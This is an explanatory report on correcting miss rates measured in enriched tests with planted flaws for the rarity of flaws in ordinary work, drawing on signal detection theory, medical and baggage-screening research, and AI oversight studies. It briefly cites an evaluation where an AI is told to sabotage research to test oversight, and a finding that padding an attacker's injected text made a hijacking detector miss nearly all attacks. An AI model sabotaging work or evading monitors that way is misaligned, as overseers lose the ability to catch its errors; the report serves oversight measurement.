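# Estimating miss rates at natural prevalence from tests with many planted flaws

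## Why a miss rate measured with many planted flaws may not hold when flaws are rare

Many organisations have people check AI outputs before anyone relies on them. For example, doctors read AI-drafted replies to patients, and annotators check the labels a model proposes for a dataset. To test how well this checking works, an organisation can insert known errors, called seeded flaws, into some items, mix these with sound ones, and count how many errors the reviewers catch. The miss rate is the share of flawed items that a reviewer passes as sound.

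Suppose a hospital's AI system drafts replies to patients, and 3 in 1,000 drafts contain a serious error. This 0.3% is the natural prevalence, meaning the share of flawed items in ordinary work. The hospital tests its reviewers on 200 drafts, half of them with a planted error, and the reviewers miss 7 of the 100 errors. This is called an enriched test because flaws are far more common in it than in ordinary work. The test gives a miss rate of 7% at a prevalence of 50%, but the hospital needs the miss rate at the natural prevalence of 0.3%. Two decades of experiments give good reason to expect that rate to be higher, perhaps several times higher, even with the same reviewers and the same errors.

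Tests with planted flaws already inform judgements about AI oversight. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, which *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) summarises, doctors reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes metrics for tracking how far AI companies have automated their own research. One is a test of the same form, in which an AI system is instructed to sabotage the research process and the metric is the percentage of its attempts that the company's oversight detects. The paper acknowledges that a controlled experiment does not quite measure the oversight a company achieves in practice. For that, it lists a separate metric, the share of AI-generated outputs that have defects under each level of oversight. Measuring this share requires someone to find the defects.

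### Why tests are enriched

Finding natural flaws takes the most work. At 0.3% prevalence, an organisation that wants 50 of them to score its reviewers on has to go through about 16,700 items (50 divided by 0.003). At 0.1%, it has to go through 50,000. An enriched test in which half the items are flawed supplies 50 flaws in 100 items.

Someone more reliable than the reviewers must also establish the truth about every item, including those the reviewers passed, because that is where all the misses are. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes the same difficulty in breast-cancer screening, where three or four women in 1,000 have cancer. A woman whose cancer was missed may leave the clinic, and the researcher never learns that an error occurred. Checking only a sample of the passed items is of limited help because so few of them are flawed. If reviewers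 miss 30% of flaws at 0.3% prevalence, only about one passed item in 1,100 is flawed.

Even after all this work, the estimate is fairly rough. For example, 15 misses among 50 natural flaws give an estimated miss rate of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 44%.

Another audit takes less work, but it limits the share of released items that are flawed, not the miss rate. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how many consecutive AI drafts an auditor must find clean to claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below a given ceiling. The answer is roughly 3 divided by the ceiling, or 352 drafts for a ceiling of 0.85%. An organisation could apply the same rule to items its reviewers have passed. But the share of those items that are flawed is roughly the natural prevalence multiplied by the miss rate, so a low share may mean either that the reviewers are careful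 or that the model makes few errors. If one item in 1,000 were flawed, only about 0.1% of released items would be flawed even if a reviewer passed everything unread.

Experimenters plant many flaws because reviewers have limited time. A radiologist might read thousands of cases in a year, as Wolfe remarks, but could not read that many in an afternoon.

### What happens when targets become rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published the founding experiment in 2005. They asked people with no professional training to look for tools in cluttered images designed to capture some of the overlap and ambiguity of medical and luggage X-rays. Students and other volunteers can do far more trials than radiologists can, so the experimenters could run 2,000 trials at low prevalence and a few hundred at high prevalence. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only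 1% did. They also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* restates these miss rates and lists many later demonstrations, in tasks from letter search to driving hazards and mammograms.

The result has held up well. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe miss rates that rise from 10% to 30% or 40% when only prevalence changes, although the size of the effect varies with the task and with whether observers are told if their answers were right. The effect also occurs in experts. Wolfe reports that radiologists missed the same cancers more than twice as often when they were scattered through ordinary screening work as when half the cases in a session had cancer.

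In their meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, Caruso and colleagues counted any prevalence from 1% to 30% as low. Prevalence in cancer screening and airport baggage checks is well below 1%, so much of what counts as rare in laboratory work would be common in the jobs it is meant to represent. This limitation matters a good deal when applying the results to a problem with 0.3% prevalence.

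### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, can describe what changes when flaws are rare. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed items that a reviewer flags, so the miss rate is 1 − H. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags.

The theory assumes that each item gives the reviewer some evidence that it is flawed. Flawed items give more on average, but some give less than some sound items do. The reviewer flags an item when the evidence exceeds a threshold. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to human oversight of AI. Overseers gather cues until the evidence seems to warrant stepping in, and how they interpret the cues depends on their prior beliefs and on how serious they think an error would be. The belief that flaws are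 rare is one such prior belief.

Two numbers summarise the reviewer. Discriminability is how well the reviewer can tell flawed items from sound ones wherever the threshold lies, and its usual measure is

d' = z(H) − z(F).

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.93) is 1.476 and z(0.07) is −1.476. The position of the threshold is

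c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

which is zero when the threshold sits midway between the two groups and positive when the reviewer needs more evidence than that before flagging.

Suppose the hospital's reviewers wrongly flagged 7 of the 100 sound drafts in the test. Then d' is 1.476 + 1.476 = 2.95, and c is 0. Now suppose that in ordinary work they miss 30% of the errors, as the 2005 observers did. One possible explanation is that they can tell the drafts apart as well as before but demand more evidence before flagging one, in which case their false-alarm rate must have dropped from 7% to 0.76%. Another is that they flag sound drafts as often as before but have become worse at spotting errors.

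| | Enriched test | Ordinary work, higher threshold | Ordinary work, lower discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 7% | 30% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 7% | 0.76% | 7% |
| d' | 2.95 | 2.95 | 2.00 |
| c | 0 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

(In the right-hand column c rises only because the midpoint between the groups has moved. The reviewers' cut-off for a sound draft is where it was.)

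The last row refers to the ROC curve, the set of all pairs of hit rate and false-alarm rate that a reviewer can reach by moving the threshold. AUC is the area under it, 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The enriched test and the higher-threshold case are two points on one curve, while the lower-discriminability case lies on a worse curve. These figures assume that the evidence varies equally for flawed and sound items. If one converts both rates to z-scores and plots them against each other, equal variation gives a straight line with a slope of 1. When flawed items vary more, the slope, s, falls below 1, and researchers replace d' with d_a = √(2/(1+s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)], which equals d' when s is 1. (The word "sensitivity" is best left alone here: Wolfe points out that it means the hit rate in medicine and d' in psychology.)

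Caruso and colleagues say that researchers consistently attribute the effect of rarity mainly to a shift in the reviewer's threshold. With the threshold from the enriched test, 1,000 ordinary drafts would produce about 70 false alarms and 2.8 hits. With the higher threshold, they would produce under 8 false alarms and 2.1 hits. A reviewer might therefore raise the threshold to avoid more than 60 false alarms per 1,000 drafts, although this would mean missing another 0.7 errors. Whether that is a good trade depends on the error, and Wolfe thinks it is usually a bad one in screening for cancer or weapons.

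A hit rate alone doesn't show whether a system is better at telling errors from correct passages or just flags more passages. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Litvak did not measure false positives, so the difference could reflect either explanation.

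### Why reweighting the sample does not help

The test over-represents flawed items, so an obvious repair, familiar from survey work, is to give each flawed item less weight and each sound item more, until the weighted sample has the natural mix. For the hospital, a flawed draft would get a weight of 0.3/50, or 0.006, and a sound one a weight of 99.7/50, or 1.994.

This weighting does not change the miss rate, which is the probability that a reviewer passes an item given that the item is flawed. Only flawed items count toward it, and they all carry the same weight, so the weight cancels. For seven misses among 100 flaws, the weighted rate is (7 × 0.006)/(100 × 0.006), which is still 7%.

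The weights do change precision, the share of flagged items that really are flawed. In the raw test it is 93 out of 100 flags. After weighting it is 0.56 out of 14.5, or about 4%, which is a much more realistic estimate for ordinary work if the reviewers behave there as they did in the test. But if their threshold has gone up as in the table, their false-alarm rate has fallen as well, and the true precision is about 22%, more than five times the weighted figure. Weights correct for the mix of items in the sample, but not for how reviewers would have acted on a different mix.

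Weighting within the flawed group, however, can be worth doing. If a test has too many easy errors, an organisation that knows the natural proportions of easy and hard ones can reweight to match, but often it doesn't know them. All seven of the errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper, so any forecast would depend heavily on the share of omissions among real errors. Litvak says it remains unknown how the planted errors compare with errors in real papers.

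### Fixed detectors, and reviewers that adapt

Reweighting is enough for some reviewers, such as software that scores each item and compares the score with a fixed cut-off. Such software does not adjust to how often flaws occur, so its hit rate on a given kind of flaw is the same at 50% prevalence as at 0.1%.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied software of this sort. Their detectors read the record of an AI agent's actions for signs that an attacker's instructions have taken it over. In the eleven earlier evaluations that they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied the share. To get from such a test to a realistic attack rate π, they use the formula

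precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F).

One of their detectors, a simple statistical classifier, has a hit rate of 0.771 and a false-alarm rate of 0.192. With equal numbers of attacked and normal sessions, the formula gives a precision of 0.80. At a 2% attack rate it gives 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one, and at 0.1% it gives 0.004. At these low rates the detector is nearly useless to the analyst who reads its alerts, but it still misses the same share of attacks because its hit rate is 0.771 throughout.

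Even here, the hit rate holds only for the same kind of flaw and the same cut-off. This detector's hit rate fell from 0.771 to 0.033 when Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the attacker's injected text. If an organisation raises the cut-off because its analysts get too many false alerts, the hit rate changes, as it can with human reviewers.

Automated reviewers can also change how much they check depending on how common they expect flaws to be. Lijo had a language model check AI-drafted briefs, each containing nine figures, against the companies' own filings. The instructions gave the model an error rate for the drafter and stated the costs of checking and of letting an error through. When told the true error rate, the model let no wrong figures through. When told a rate ten times lower, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5%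 of briefs. This was one small experiment with one model, which was told the rate rather than learning it from experience. Still, an AI reviewer that can read or infer how rare flaws are may not keep the same hit rate when they become rarer.

Missing more errors when they are rare need not be a failing. Lijo also models a worker who weighs time spent checking against the cost of an escaped error, and whose chance of finding an error grows with the time spent. The optimal worker checks less as errors become rarer, keeping the share of released drafts with an error constant until checking is no longer worthwhile, so the miss rate rises in inverse proportion to prevalence. With the costs in Lijo's example, this worker misses 1.7% of errors at a prevalence of 50% and 17% at 5%, and below about 0.85% stops checking and misses everything. These numbers are only illustrative, because real reviewers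 do not know the error rate exactly and do not optimise like this. But the worker in the model misses more errors by putting in less effort, so a correction that allows only for a raised threshold would not capture the change.

### Three ways to estimate the natural-rate figure

One approach is to run a single enriched test and use a signal-detection model to calculate what the miss rate would be if the reviewer's threshold moved to suit rarer flaws. Another is to test reviewers at several prevalence levels, fit a curve to their miss rates and extend it down to natural prevalence. The third is to plant flaws so sparsely in ordinary work that prevalence stays close to natural, either alone or combined with enriched blocks.

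Residual bias is the systematic error that remains in the estimate after any of these corrections. If the hospital's reviewers miss 30% of errors in ordinary work, the uncorrected estimate of 7% is 23 percentage points too low, and a corrected estimate that averaged 22% would have a residual bias of −8 points. Planting more flaws in the same test would narrow the confidence interval around the corrected estimate but would not reduce this bias.

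## Correcting a single enriched test with a signal-detection model

If the rarity of errors changes only a reviewer's threshold, the reviewers' everyday performance lies on the same ROC curve as their performance in the hospital's test of 200 drafts. The test gives one point on that curve, with a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 7%. If the hospital also knows the curve's shape, it can work out the rest of the curve from that point. To estimate the everyday miss rate, it then only has to find out how far the threshold has moved, which it can do without collecting natural errors.

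Some evidence supports this assumption. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, Miyazaki (2015) found that discriminability fell slightly when targets were rare, but the change was extremely small compared with the change in threshold. Researchers disagree about how general this finding is, and everything below depends on it.

The hospital can find the threshold in two ways. It can calculate where a rational reviewer would put the threshold, given how rare errors are, or infer it from how often reviewers flag ordinary drafts. The calculation needs almost no data, but people do not follow it very closely.

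### Calculating the threshold from theory

If x is the evidence that a reviewer has about a draft, flagging the draft is the better choice when

P(flawed | x) × (V_hit − V_miss) > P(sound | x) × (V_pass − V_false alarm).

Each V is the value of one outcome, and V_pass is the value of passing a sound draft. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the draft is flawed are the odds before anyone read it, p/(1−p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a flawed draft is to produce evidence x than a sound one. So the reviewer should flag the draft when the likelihood ratio exceeds

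β = (1−p)/p × (V_pass − V_false alarm)/(V_hit − V_miss).

In logarithms this becomes a sum:

ln β = ln((1−p)/p) + ln[(V_pass − V_false alarm)/(V_hit − V_miss)].

The first term is the negative log-odds of prevalence, so it grows as flaws become rarer. The second, the payoff term, is zero when a miss is as bad as a false alarm and negative when a miss is worse.

To turn β into a threshold, measure the evidence from the midpoint between the two groups, so that sound drafts average −d'/2 and flawed drafts average +d'/2. For two normal curves of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at x is simply d' times x. The ideal threshold is therefore

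c = ln β / d'.

Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, recommend this rule as a benchmark for the decisions of people with anxiety or depression, but it applies to any yes-or-no judgement under uncertainty.

At a prevalence of 1% and with equal payoffs, an ideal reviewer with a d' of 2 has a ln β of ln(99), or 4.6, and a c of 4.6/2, or 2.3. Then z(H) = d'/2 − c = −1.3, so the reviewer catches about 10% of the flaws and misses about 90%.

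With equal payoffs, the reviewer minimises the number of wrong decisions, even though that means missing most of the flaws. Among 10,000 items with 100 flaws, this reviewer misses about 90 flaws and raises about 5 false alarms, for a total of about 95 mistakes. With the threshold at the midpoint, the same reviewer would miss only about 16 flaws but would raise about 1,570 false alarms. Passing everything unread would produce 100 mistakes, so careful reading at this prevalence prevents only about 5.

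Nobody wants a cancer screener to work like that, which is why the model includes a payoff term. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the payoff term would be −4.6, the two terms would cancel, and the ideal threshold would return to the midpoint. But the prediction then depends heavily on how much worse the reviewer considers a miss than a false alarm, which is hard to measure.

The hospital can avoid this number by predicting the shift between test and work rather than the threshold itself. If the payoffs are the same in both, they drop out:

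c_nat − c_test = [ln((1−p_nat)/p_nat) − ln((1−p_test)/p_test)] / d'.

Lowering prevalence from 50% to 0.3% adds 5.81 to ln β. With the hospital reviewers' d' of 2.95, the threshold should rise by 1.97, and the reviewers should miss 69% of errors. But the payoffs may well differ between the test and real work, because in a test a missed error harms no patient and a false alarm delays nobody's work.

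### Why people shift less than the ideal

Real observers usually move their thresholds in the right direction and stop too soon. Psychologists call this conservatism. (The word is a little confusing here, since a reviewer who is conservative in this sense flags more items than the ideal reviewer would when flaws are rare.)

Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, measured the shortfall in an online experiment in which 319 people judged which of two squares contained more dots. On some trials, a cue told them that one side was three times as likely to be correct. The median threshold moved by 0.55 to 0.75, depending on the side and on whether the cue came before or after the squares. The median ideal shift was 0.76 to 0.95, so people moved roughly 70% to 80% of the ideal distance. When the cue instead offered three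 times the reward for one side, the ideal shift was about 0.7 and people moved by only 0.2 to 0.3.

In the first result, the cue's stated odds were three to one, but it was right on only 66% of trials, which is about two to one. Measured against the true odds, people shifted slightly too far. They received no feedback after each trial, so they had little reason to doubt the stated odds. A reviewer of AI drafts, by contrast, is often not told the error rate and has to learn it from the drafts.

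Locke and Robinson describe several possible causes of conservatism, and two of them seem especially relevant to reviewers:

- People learn from experience how common things are, but slowly, and their estimates tend to stay too close to 50%.
- People may overrate their own ability. Since d' is in the denominator of the ideal rule, someone who believes it is higher than it is will shift too little. If the reviewer with a d' of 2 believed it was 3, the threshold at 1% prevalence would be 1.5 rather than 2.3, and the miss rate would be 70% instead of 90%.

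They also suggest that people want to be right even when the rewards favour a different answer, which could help explain why they respond so weakly to rewards. In a tone-discrimination study that Locke and Robinson reanalysed, correctly identifying one tone earned four times as much as correctly identifying the other. The ideal threshold was −0.4, but the healthy volunteers averaged only −0.13.

Distorted beliefs about probabilities and money do not seem to fully explain why people set suboptimal thresholds. Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, first used choices between lotteries to measure how each person weighed probabilities and sums of money. They then gave the same people a visual detection task and calculated where each threshold should lie given that person's weights. The actual thresholds were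 still not close to these personal optima. A better predictor was how steeply the person's subjective gain rose as the threshold began to move away from neutral. On this account, people move their threshold according to how much the move seems to be worth, rather than finding the best threshold and adopting it.

In the experiment that most resembles checking text, Chi and Drury (1998, *Do people choose an optimal response criterion in an inspection task?*) had ten people inspect numbers printed on computer-generated images of circuit chips, and varied the defect rate and the payoffs. Of five optimisation models, the best fit was an expected-utility model that they had modified to allow for "sluggish beta", the tendency to shift the response criterion too little.

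A practical version of the theoretical prediction therefore multiplies the ideal shift by a fraction, k. The hospital example shows how much depends on k:

| Share of the ideal shift (k) | Threshold (c) | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 16% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 31% | 0.70% |
| 0.75 | 1.48 | 50% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 1.97 | 69% | 0.03% |

A natural miss rate of 30%, as in the example so far, would correspond to a k of just under a half. But the hospital could not have known this in advance, because estimates of k at odds of three to one provide little information about k at odds of 332 to one (a prevalence of 0.3%). The shortfall also differs between easy and hard judgements. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* reports that thresholds fell further short of the ideal when lower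 contrast made the evidence weaker.

To estimate k reliably, the hospital would need data from similar reviewers doing similar work at similarly low prevalence, and with such data it would hardly need the theory. The ideal rule shows that a large rise in misses would not be surprising, but the size of that rise remains mostly unknown.

### Inferring the threshold from the flag rate

Ordinary work already contains a good deal of information about the threshold. When flaws are rare, nearly all items are sound, so nearly all opportunities to flag something are opportunities for a false alarm. The flag rate, q, is

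q = pH + (1−p)F.

At low prevalence the first term is tiny, and q is close to the false-alarm rate. The hospital does not know H, but H must lie between 0 and 1, which gives

(q−p)/(1−p) ≤ F ≤ q/(1−p).

Suppose the hospital's reviewers work at the higher threshold from the earlier example. In 10,000 ordinary drafts they flag about 97, made up of 21 of the 30 flawed drafts and 76 sound ones. The hospital sees only the total, a flag rate of 0.97%. With a prevalence of 0.3%, the bounds on the false-alarm rate are 0.67% and 0.97%, and the true value is 0.76%.

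The next step is to move along the ROC curve from the test's false-alarm rate to the natural one. If the curve is a straight line of slope s after both rates are converted to z-scores, then

z(H_nat) = z(H_test) + s[z(F_nat) − z(F_test)].

With s equal to 1, the two bounds give natural miss rates of 32% and 27%. The true rate in the example is 30%, and the uncorrected test gave 7%. The corrected estimates are much closer to the true rate, and the only extra work is counting flags. The hospital also doesn't have to assume or model why reviewers chose their threshold, because slow learning, overconfidence and private views about how bad a miss is all affect the flag rate.

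The bounds are narrow when the flag rate is several times the prevalence. If reviewers flagged only 0.4% of drafts, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.4%, and the predicted miss rate anywhere from 38% to 55%. If the flag rate is at or below the prevalence, every flag might be a hit, so the lower bound on the false-alarm rate is zero or negative and gives the hospital no information.

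The hospital can do better by solving the ROC-curve and flag-rate equations together, since both link H to F. With a flag rate of 0.4% and a prevalence of 0.3%, only a miss rate of about 45% satisfies both. A rough estimate of prevalence is enough, because the answer would only change to about 43% if the true prevalence were 0.2%, or about 48% if it were 0.4%. Better still, someone can check the flagged drafts and count the false alarms directly. In the example, that means checking 97 of 10,000 drafts, which is far less work than looking for misses among the other 9,903.

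The flag rate is useful only if several conditions hold. A flag has to mean the same thing in the test and at work. Suppose doctors also send back 2% of ordinary drafts because they dislike the tone. If the hospital counts these as flags, the false-alarm rate appears to be nearly 3%, and the corrected miss rate comes out at about 15% rather than 30%. The sound drafts in the test should also be typical of ordinary ones. If the test designers picked unusually confusing ones, false alarms would fall at work partly because the drafts there are easier, and the correction would overestimate the rise in the threshold.

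Even when these conditions hold, a small test gives a rough answer. With 100 flawed and 100 sound drafts, sampling error in both test rates is alone enough to put the corrected miss rate between about 15% and 50%, at 95% confidence. Adding sound drafts is easy and reduces this error somewhat, but it also lowers the prevalence in the test.

### When flawed items vary more than sound ones

The calculations so far used a slope of 1, which is often wrong. Some errors are glaring and others are subtle, so the evidence may vary more among flawed drafts than among sound ones. In the normal model, the slope, s, is the standard deviation of the evidence for sound drafts divided by that for flawed drafts. A slope of 0.6 means that the standard deviation for flawed drafts is about 1.7 times as large.

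The slope determines how many hits a reviewer loses for a given drop in false alarms. If flawed items vary widely, many of them lie far above the threshold, so raising it loses fewer hits. Along a line of slope s, d_a stays constant, while d' appears to change even though the reviewer's ability has not.

*Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks* (Swets, 1986) covers ROC curves from psychology experiments and from fields such as medical imaging, document retrieval and weather forecasting. Nearly all were close to straight on z-score axes, but their slopes varied, mostly between 0.5 and 1.5. For radiologists looking for brain lesions, the pooled slopes were 0.61 with CT scans and 0.51 with radionuclide scans. For technicians looking for abnormal cervical cells, the slope was 1.33. Slopes in document retrieval were typically between 1.0 and 1.3, perhaps because the few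 documents relevant to a query resemble each other more than the irrelevant ones do.

If the hospital reviewers' false-alarm rate fell from 7% to 0.76%, the corrected miss rate would be 16% with a slope of 0.5, 18% with 0.6, 30% with 1 and 48% with 1.5. So with a single pair of test rates, the estimate can vary threefold depending on the slope, even if the hospital knows the natural false-alarm rate exactly. Swets could explain only some of the variation in slopes, and the right slope is unclear for a task like checking drafts, which resembles document retrieval about as much as it resembles reading X-rays.

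Unequal variation also affects the theoretical route, because the log likelihood ratio is no longer proportional to the evidence and c = ln β / d' therefore does not hold. With a slope of 0.6 and equal payoffs, the ideal hospital reviewer would miss about 41% of errors at 0.3% prevalence, compared with 69% when the slope is 1.

### Estimating the slope from confidence ratings

An analyst can estimate the slope from the enriched test itself if reviewers say how confident they are. Suppose each reviewer flags or passes a draft and then rates their confidence in that decision from 1 to 5. The answers form ten ordered categories, from the most confident pass to the most confident flag. The analyst can place a cutoff between any two neighbouring categories and treat everything above it as flagged. Each of the nine possible cutoffs gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, as if the reviewer had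 used a different threshold. The slope of a straight line fitted through these nine points on z-score axes estimates s.

Two points are enough to calculate a slope. The hospital's reviewers flag 93% of flawed drafts and 7% of sound ones. If their confident flags alone covered 87% of flawed drafts and 2% of sound ones, z(H) would fall by 0.35 and z(F) by 0.58, giving a slope of about 0.6. In practice, analysts fit all the points by maximum likelihood because both rates contain sampling error.

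Ratings also show part of the curve toward the lower false-alarm rate the hospital needs. A rate of 2% is much closer to 0.76% than 7% is. But observing ten false alarms at a rate of 0.76% would take about 1,300 sound drafts, so the last part of the curve usually has to be extrapolated. Ratings from one session also cannot show whether reviewers discriminate equally well when flaws are rare. Swets notes that the rating method is relatively insensitive to influences, such as prior probability, that might change accuracy from one threshold to another.

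### Evidence from airport screeners

Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested how stable d' and d_a are when professional screeners change their thresholds. In their first experiment, 31 screeners examined 128 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a prohibited item. For two blocks, they worked as they would at a checkpoint. For the other two, they were to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Half of the prohibited items were familiar from training, and half were new.

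Ten of the 31 screeners rejected few or no additional bags under the stricter instruction. Sterchi and colleagues excluded them because they wanted to see how the measures change when the threshold moves. Among the other 21, the average hit rate rose from 79% to 90% for familiar items and from 58% to 71% for new items, while the false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%. The screeners' ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones fell significantly when measured by d', but did not change significantly when measured by d_a with a slope of 0.6.

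The screeners probably hadn't become worse, since they took longer over each image under the stricter instruction, and eye tracking showed no significant difference in how often they looked at the prohibited item. The more likely explanation is that d' assumes the wrong slope. But the slope estimates were imprecise. For familiar items, the median was 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.75.

The second experiment gave a much more precise estimate. Sterchi and colleagues had 124 screeners judge 128 images, again half with a prohibited item, and rate their confidence on a five-point scale. After two exclusions, the average slope was 0.54, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.60, and the pooled points lay roughly on a straight line. Earlier baggage experiments that varied prevalence found slopes of about 0.6. Instructions, confidence ratings and changes in prevalence therefore all seem to produce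 similar curves, which gives some support to using one to predict another.

The flag-rate correction can be tried on the published averages. In this trial, the stricter instruction serves as the test and checkpoint behaviour as ordinary work, for which only the false-alarm rate of 9% is assumed to be known. For familiar items, z(H) in the test is z(0.90) = 1.28, and z(F) falls from −0.67 in the test to −1.34 in ordinary work. With a slope of 1, the predicted z(H) in ordinary work is 1.28 − 0.67 ≈ 0.62, or 27% misses. With a slope of 0.6, it is 0.88, or 19% misses. These predictions were calculated for this report from the averages, and Sterchi and colleagues do not report them.

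| | Miss rate without correction | Predicted, s = 1 | Predicted, s = 0.6 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar items | 10% | 27% | 19% | 21% |
| New items | 29% | 54% | 44% | 42% |

With a slope of 0.6, the correction comes within about 2 percentage points both times. With a slope of 1, it overshoots, and for new items the corrected estimate is 12 points too high, hardly better than the uncorrected estimate, which is 13 points too low.

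The conditions of this trial favoured the calculation, however. The slope of 0.6 came from very similar tasks, including earlier baggage experiments, so the trial does not show how well the calculation would work for an unfamiliar task. Half the bags contained a prohibited item under both instructions, so the trial did not test the effect of rarity. The false-alarm rate fell from 25% to 9%, a smaller change on the z-score scale than the hospital's fall from 7% to 0.76%.

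Sterchi and colleagues advise against assuming a slope of 0.5 to 0.6 everywhere. They suspect it approaches 1 when targets are very hard to detect, and they cite one study of newly trained screeners whose results imply a slope above 1. Without confidence ratings, they recommend analysing baggage data with slopes of both 0.5 and 1. The hospital would then report a corrected miss rate of 16% to 30%, if the baggage range of slopes applied to drafts at all.

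Pooling reviewers can also bias the correction when some of them, like the ten screeners who did not shift, keep the same threshold. Suppose that half of the hospital's reviewers raise their threshold as in the example and the other half keep the one from the test. Their true average miss rate is 18.5%, but if the hospital pools everyone's flags before applying the correction with a slope of 1, it gets 12%. This happens because converting average rates to z-scores gives a different result from converting each reviewer's rates and then averaging. Correcting each reviewer separately avoids this bias, but it requires enough test items per reviewer to estimate two rates and preferably a slope.

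### Whether the curve is straight

All these corrections assume a straight line on z-score axes, but some data don't fit one. Hofer and Schwaninger (2004), in *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening*, collected confidence ratings from 62 people looking for improvised explosive devices in X-ray images of bags, before and after training. None of the pooled curves was straight on z-score axes, and they seemed to depart further from a straight line after training. On ordinary axes, two straight segments with a bend between them appeared to fit better. A theory in which a person either detects something or doesn't, with no degrees of evidence in between, predicts that shape.

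The difference could be large at low prevalence. Below the bend, a reviewer can reduce false alarms only by ignoring some detections at random, so hits fall in the same proportion. If the hospital's test result lay exactly at the bend, cutting false alarms from 7% to 0.76% would cut hits from 93% to 10%. The miss rate would be 90%, compared with 30% on the straight line with a slope of 1.

That extreme case is probably not the one to plan for. Swets knew of no empirical curves that supported a form other than the straight line, and one of his examples rested on some 17,000 rain forecasts. Schwaninger and other researchers later found roughly straight lines with 122 screeners. However, the curves agree best in the middle, where experimenters have plenty of data, but the hospital needs the end where false alarms are rare. A test with a few thousand sound drafts and confidence ratings would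 show whether the line stays straight at that end.

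## Testing at several prevalence levels and extending the curve

The hospital could test its reviewers with errors in 50%, 10% and 2% of drafts, fit a line to the results and extend the line to 0.3%. This would let it observe how their behavior changes as errors become rarer, instead of inferring that from a single enriched test.

With this approach, the hospital does not need to know why reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare. Reviewers might demand more evidence, read faster or pay less attention, and in each case the extra misses would show up in the data. But the hospital has to assume that the trend between 50% and 2% continues down to 0.3%, where it has no data.

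### The model

A simple model of the hit rate is

z(H) = a + b × ln(p/(1−p)).

The logarithm is the log-odds of prevalence, which are 0 at 50%, −2.2 at 10%, −3.9 at 2% and −5.8 at 0.3%. So a is z(H) at 50% prevalence, and b is how much z(H) drops for each one-unit drop in the log-odds.

Suppose the hospital's reviewers miss 7% of errors at 50% prevalence and 30% at 0.3%, and a straight line connects the two. Then a is 1.48, b is 0.16, and the reviewers miss 13% of errors at 10% prevalence and 20% at 2%. If the hospital measured the miss rates at 50%, 10% and 2% prevalence, it could therefore predict the 30% miss rate at 0.3% without finding any natural errors.

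Signal detection theory gives some reason to use these scales. An ideal reviewer's threshold moves in proportion to the log-odds of prevalence. If real reviewers move their thresholds by a constant fraction k of the ideal distance, and d' stays the same, then z(H) is a straight line in the log-odds and b equals k/d'. However, k may not be constant.

The hospital should also fit a line to the false alarms:

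z(F) = a′ + b′ × ln(p/(1−p)).

If only the threshold moves, b/b′ equals the ROC slope, s, which the hospital can estimate independently using confidence ratings. A ratio larger than s would suggest that reviewers also get worse at telling flawed drafts from sound ones as flaws become rarer. The hospital can also check the false-alarm line's prediction against the flag rate in ordinary work. If the line predicts false alarms on 1% of drafts and reviewers flag 5%, something other than prevalence must differ between the tests and the work.

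Reviewers differ, so the model should give each one a separate intercept and, if there is enough data, a separate slope. To predict the overall miss rate, the hospital should average the reviewers' individual predicted rates, because that average differs from the typical reviewer's rate. For example, if z(H) has a standard deviation of 1 across reviewers and the median reviewer catches 70% of errors, the group catches only about 64% overall.

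### Designing the tests

Any two points lie on a straight line, so the hospital needs at least three levels to see whether the relationship bends. It makes sense to space them by ratio and go as low as the budget allows. In *Characterizing Human Performance*, Speed, Wheeler and colleagues used prevalences of 50%, 10%, 1% and 0.1%, with a different group at each. Everyone searched for a perfect letter T among imperfect ones for 1,000 trials, and the last trial always contained a target. The groups are easy to compare because everyone faces the same final test after the same amount of work. But at 0.1% prevalence each person supplies only one scored target, so it would take about 80 people to measure a miss rate of 30% to within 10 percentage points.

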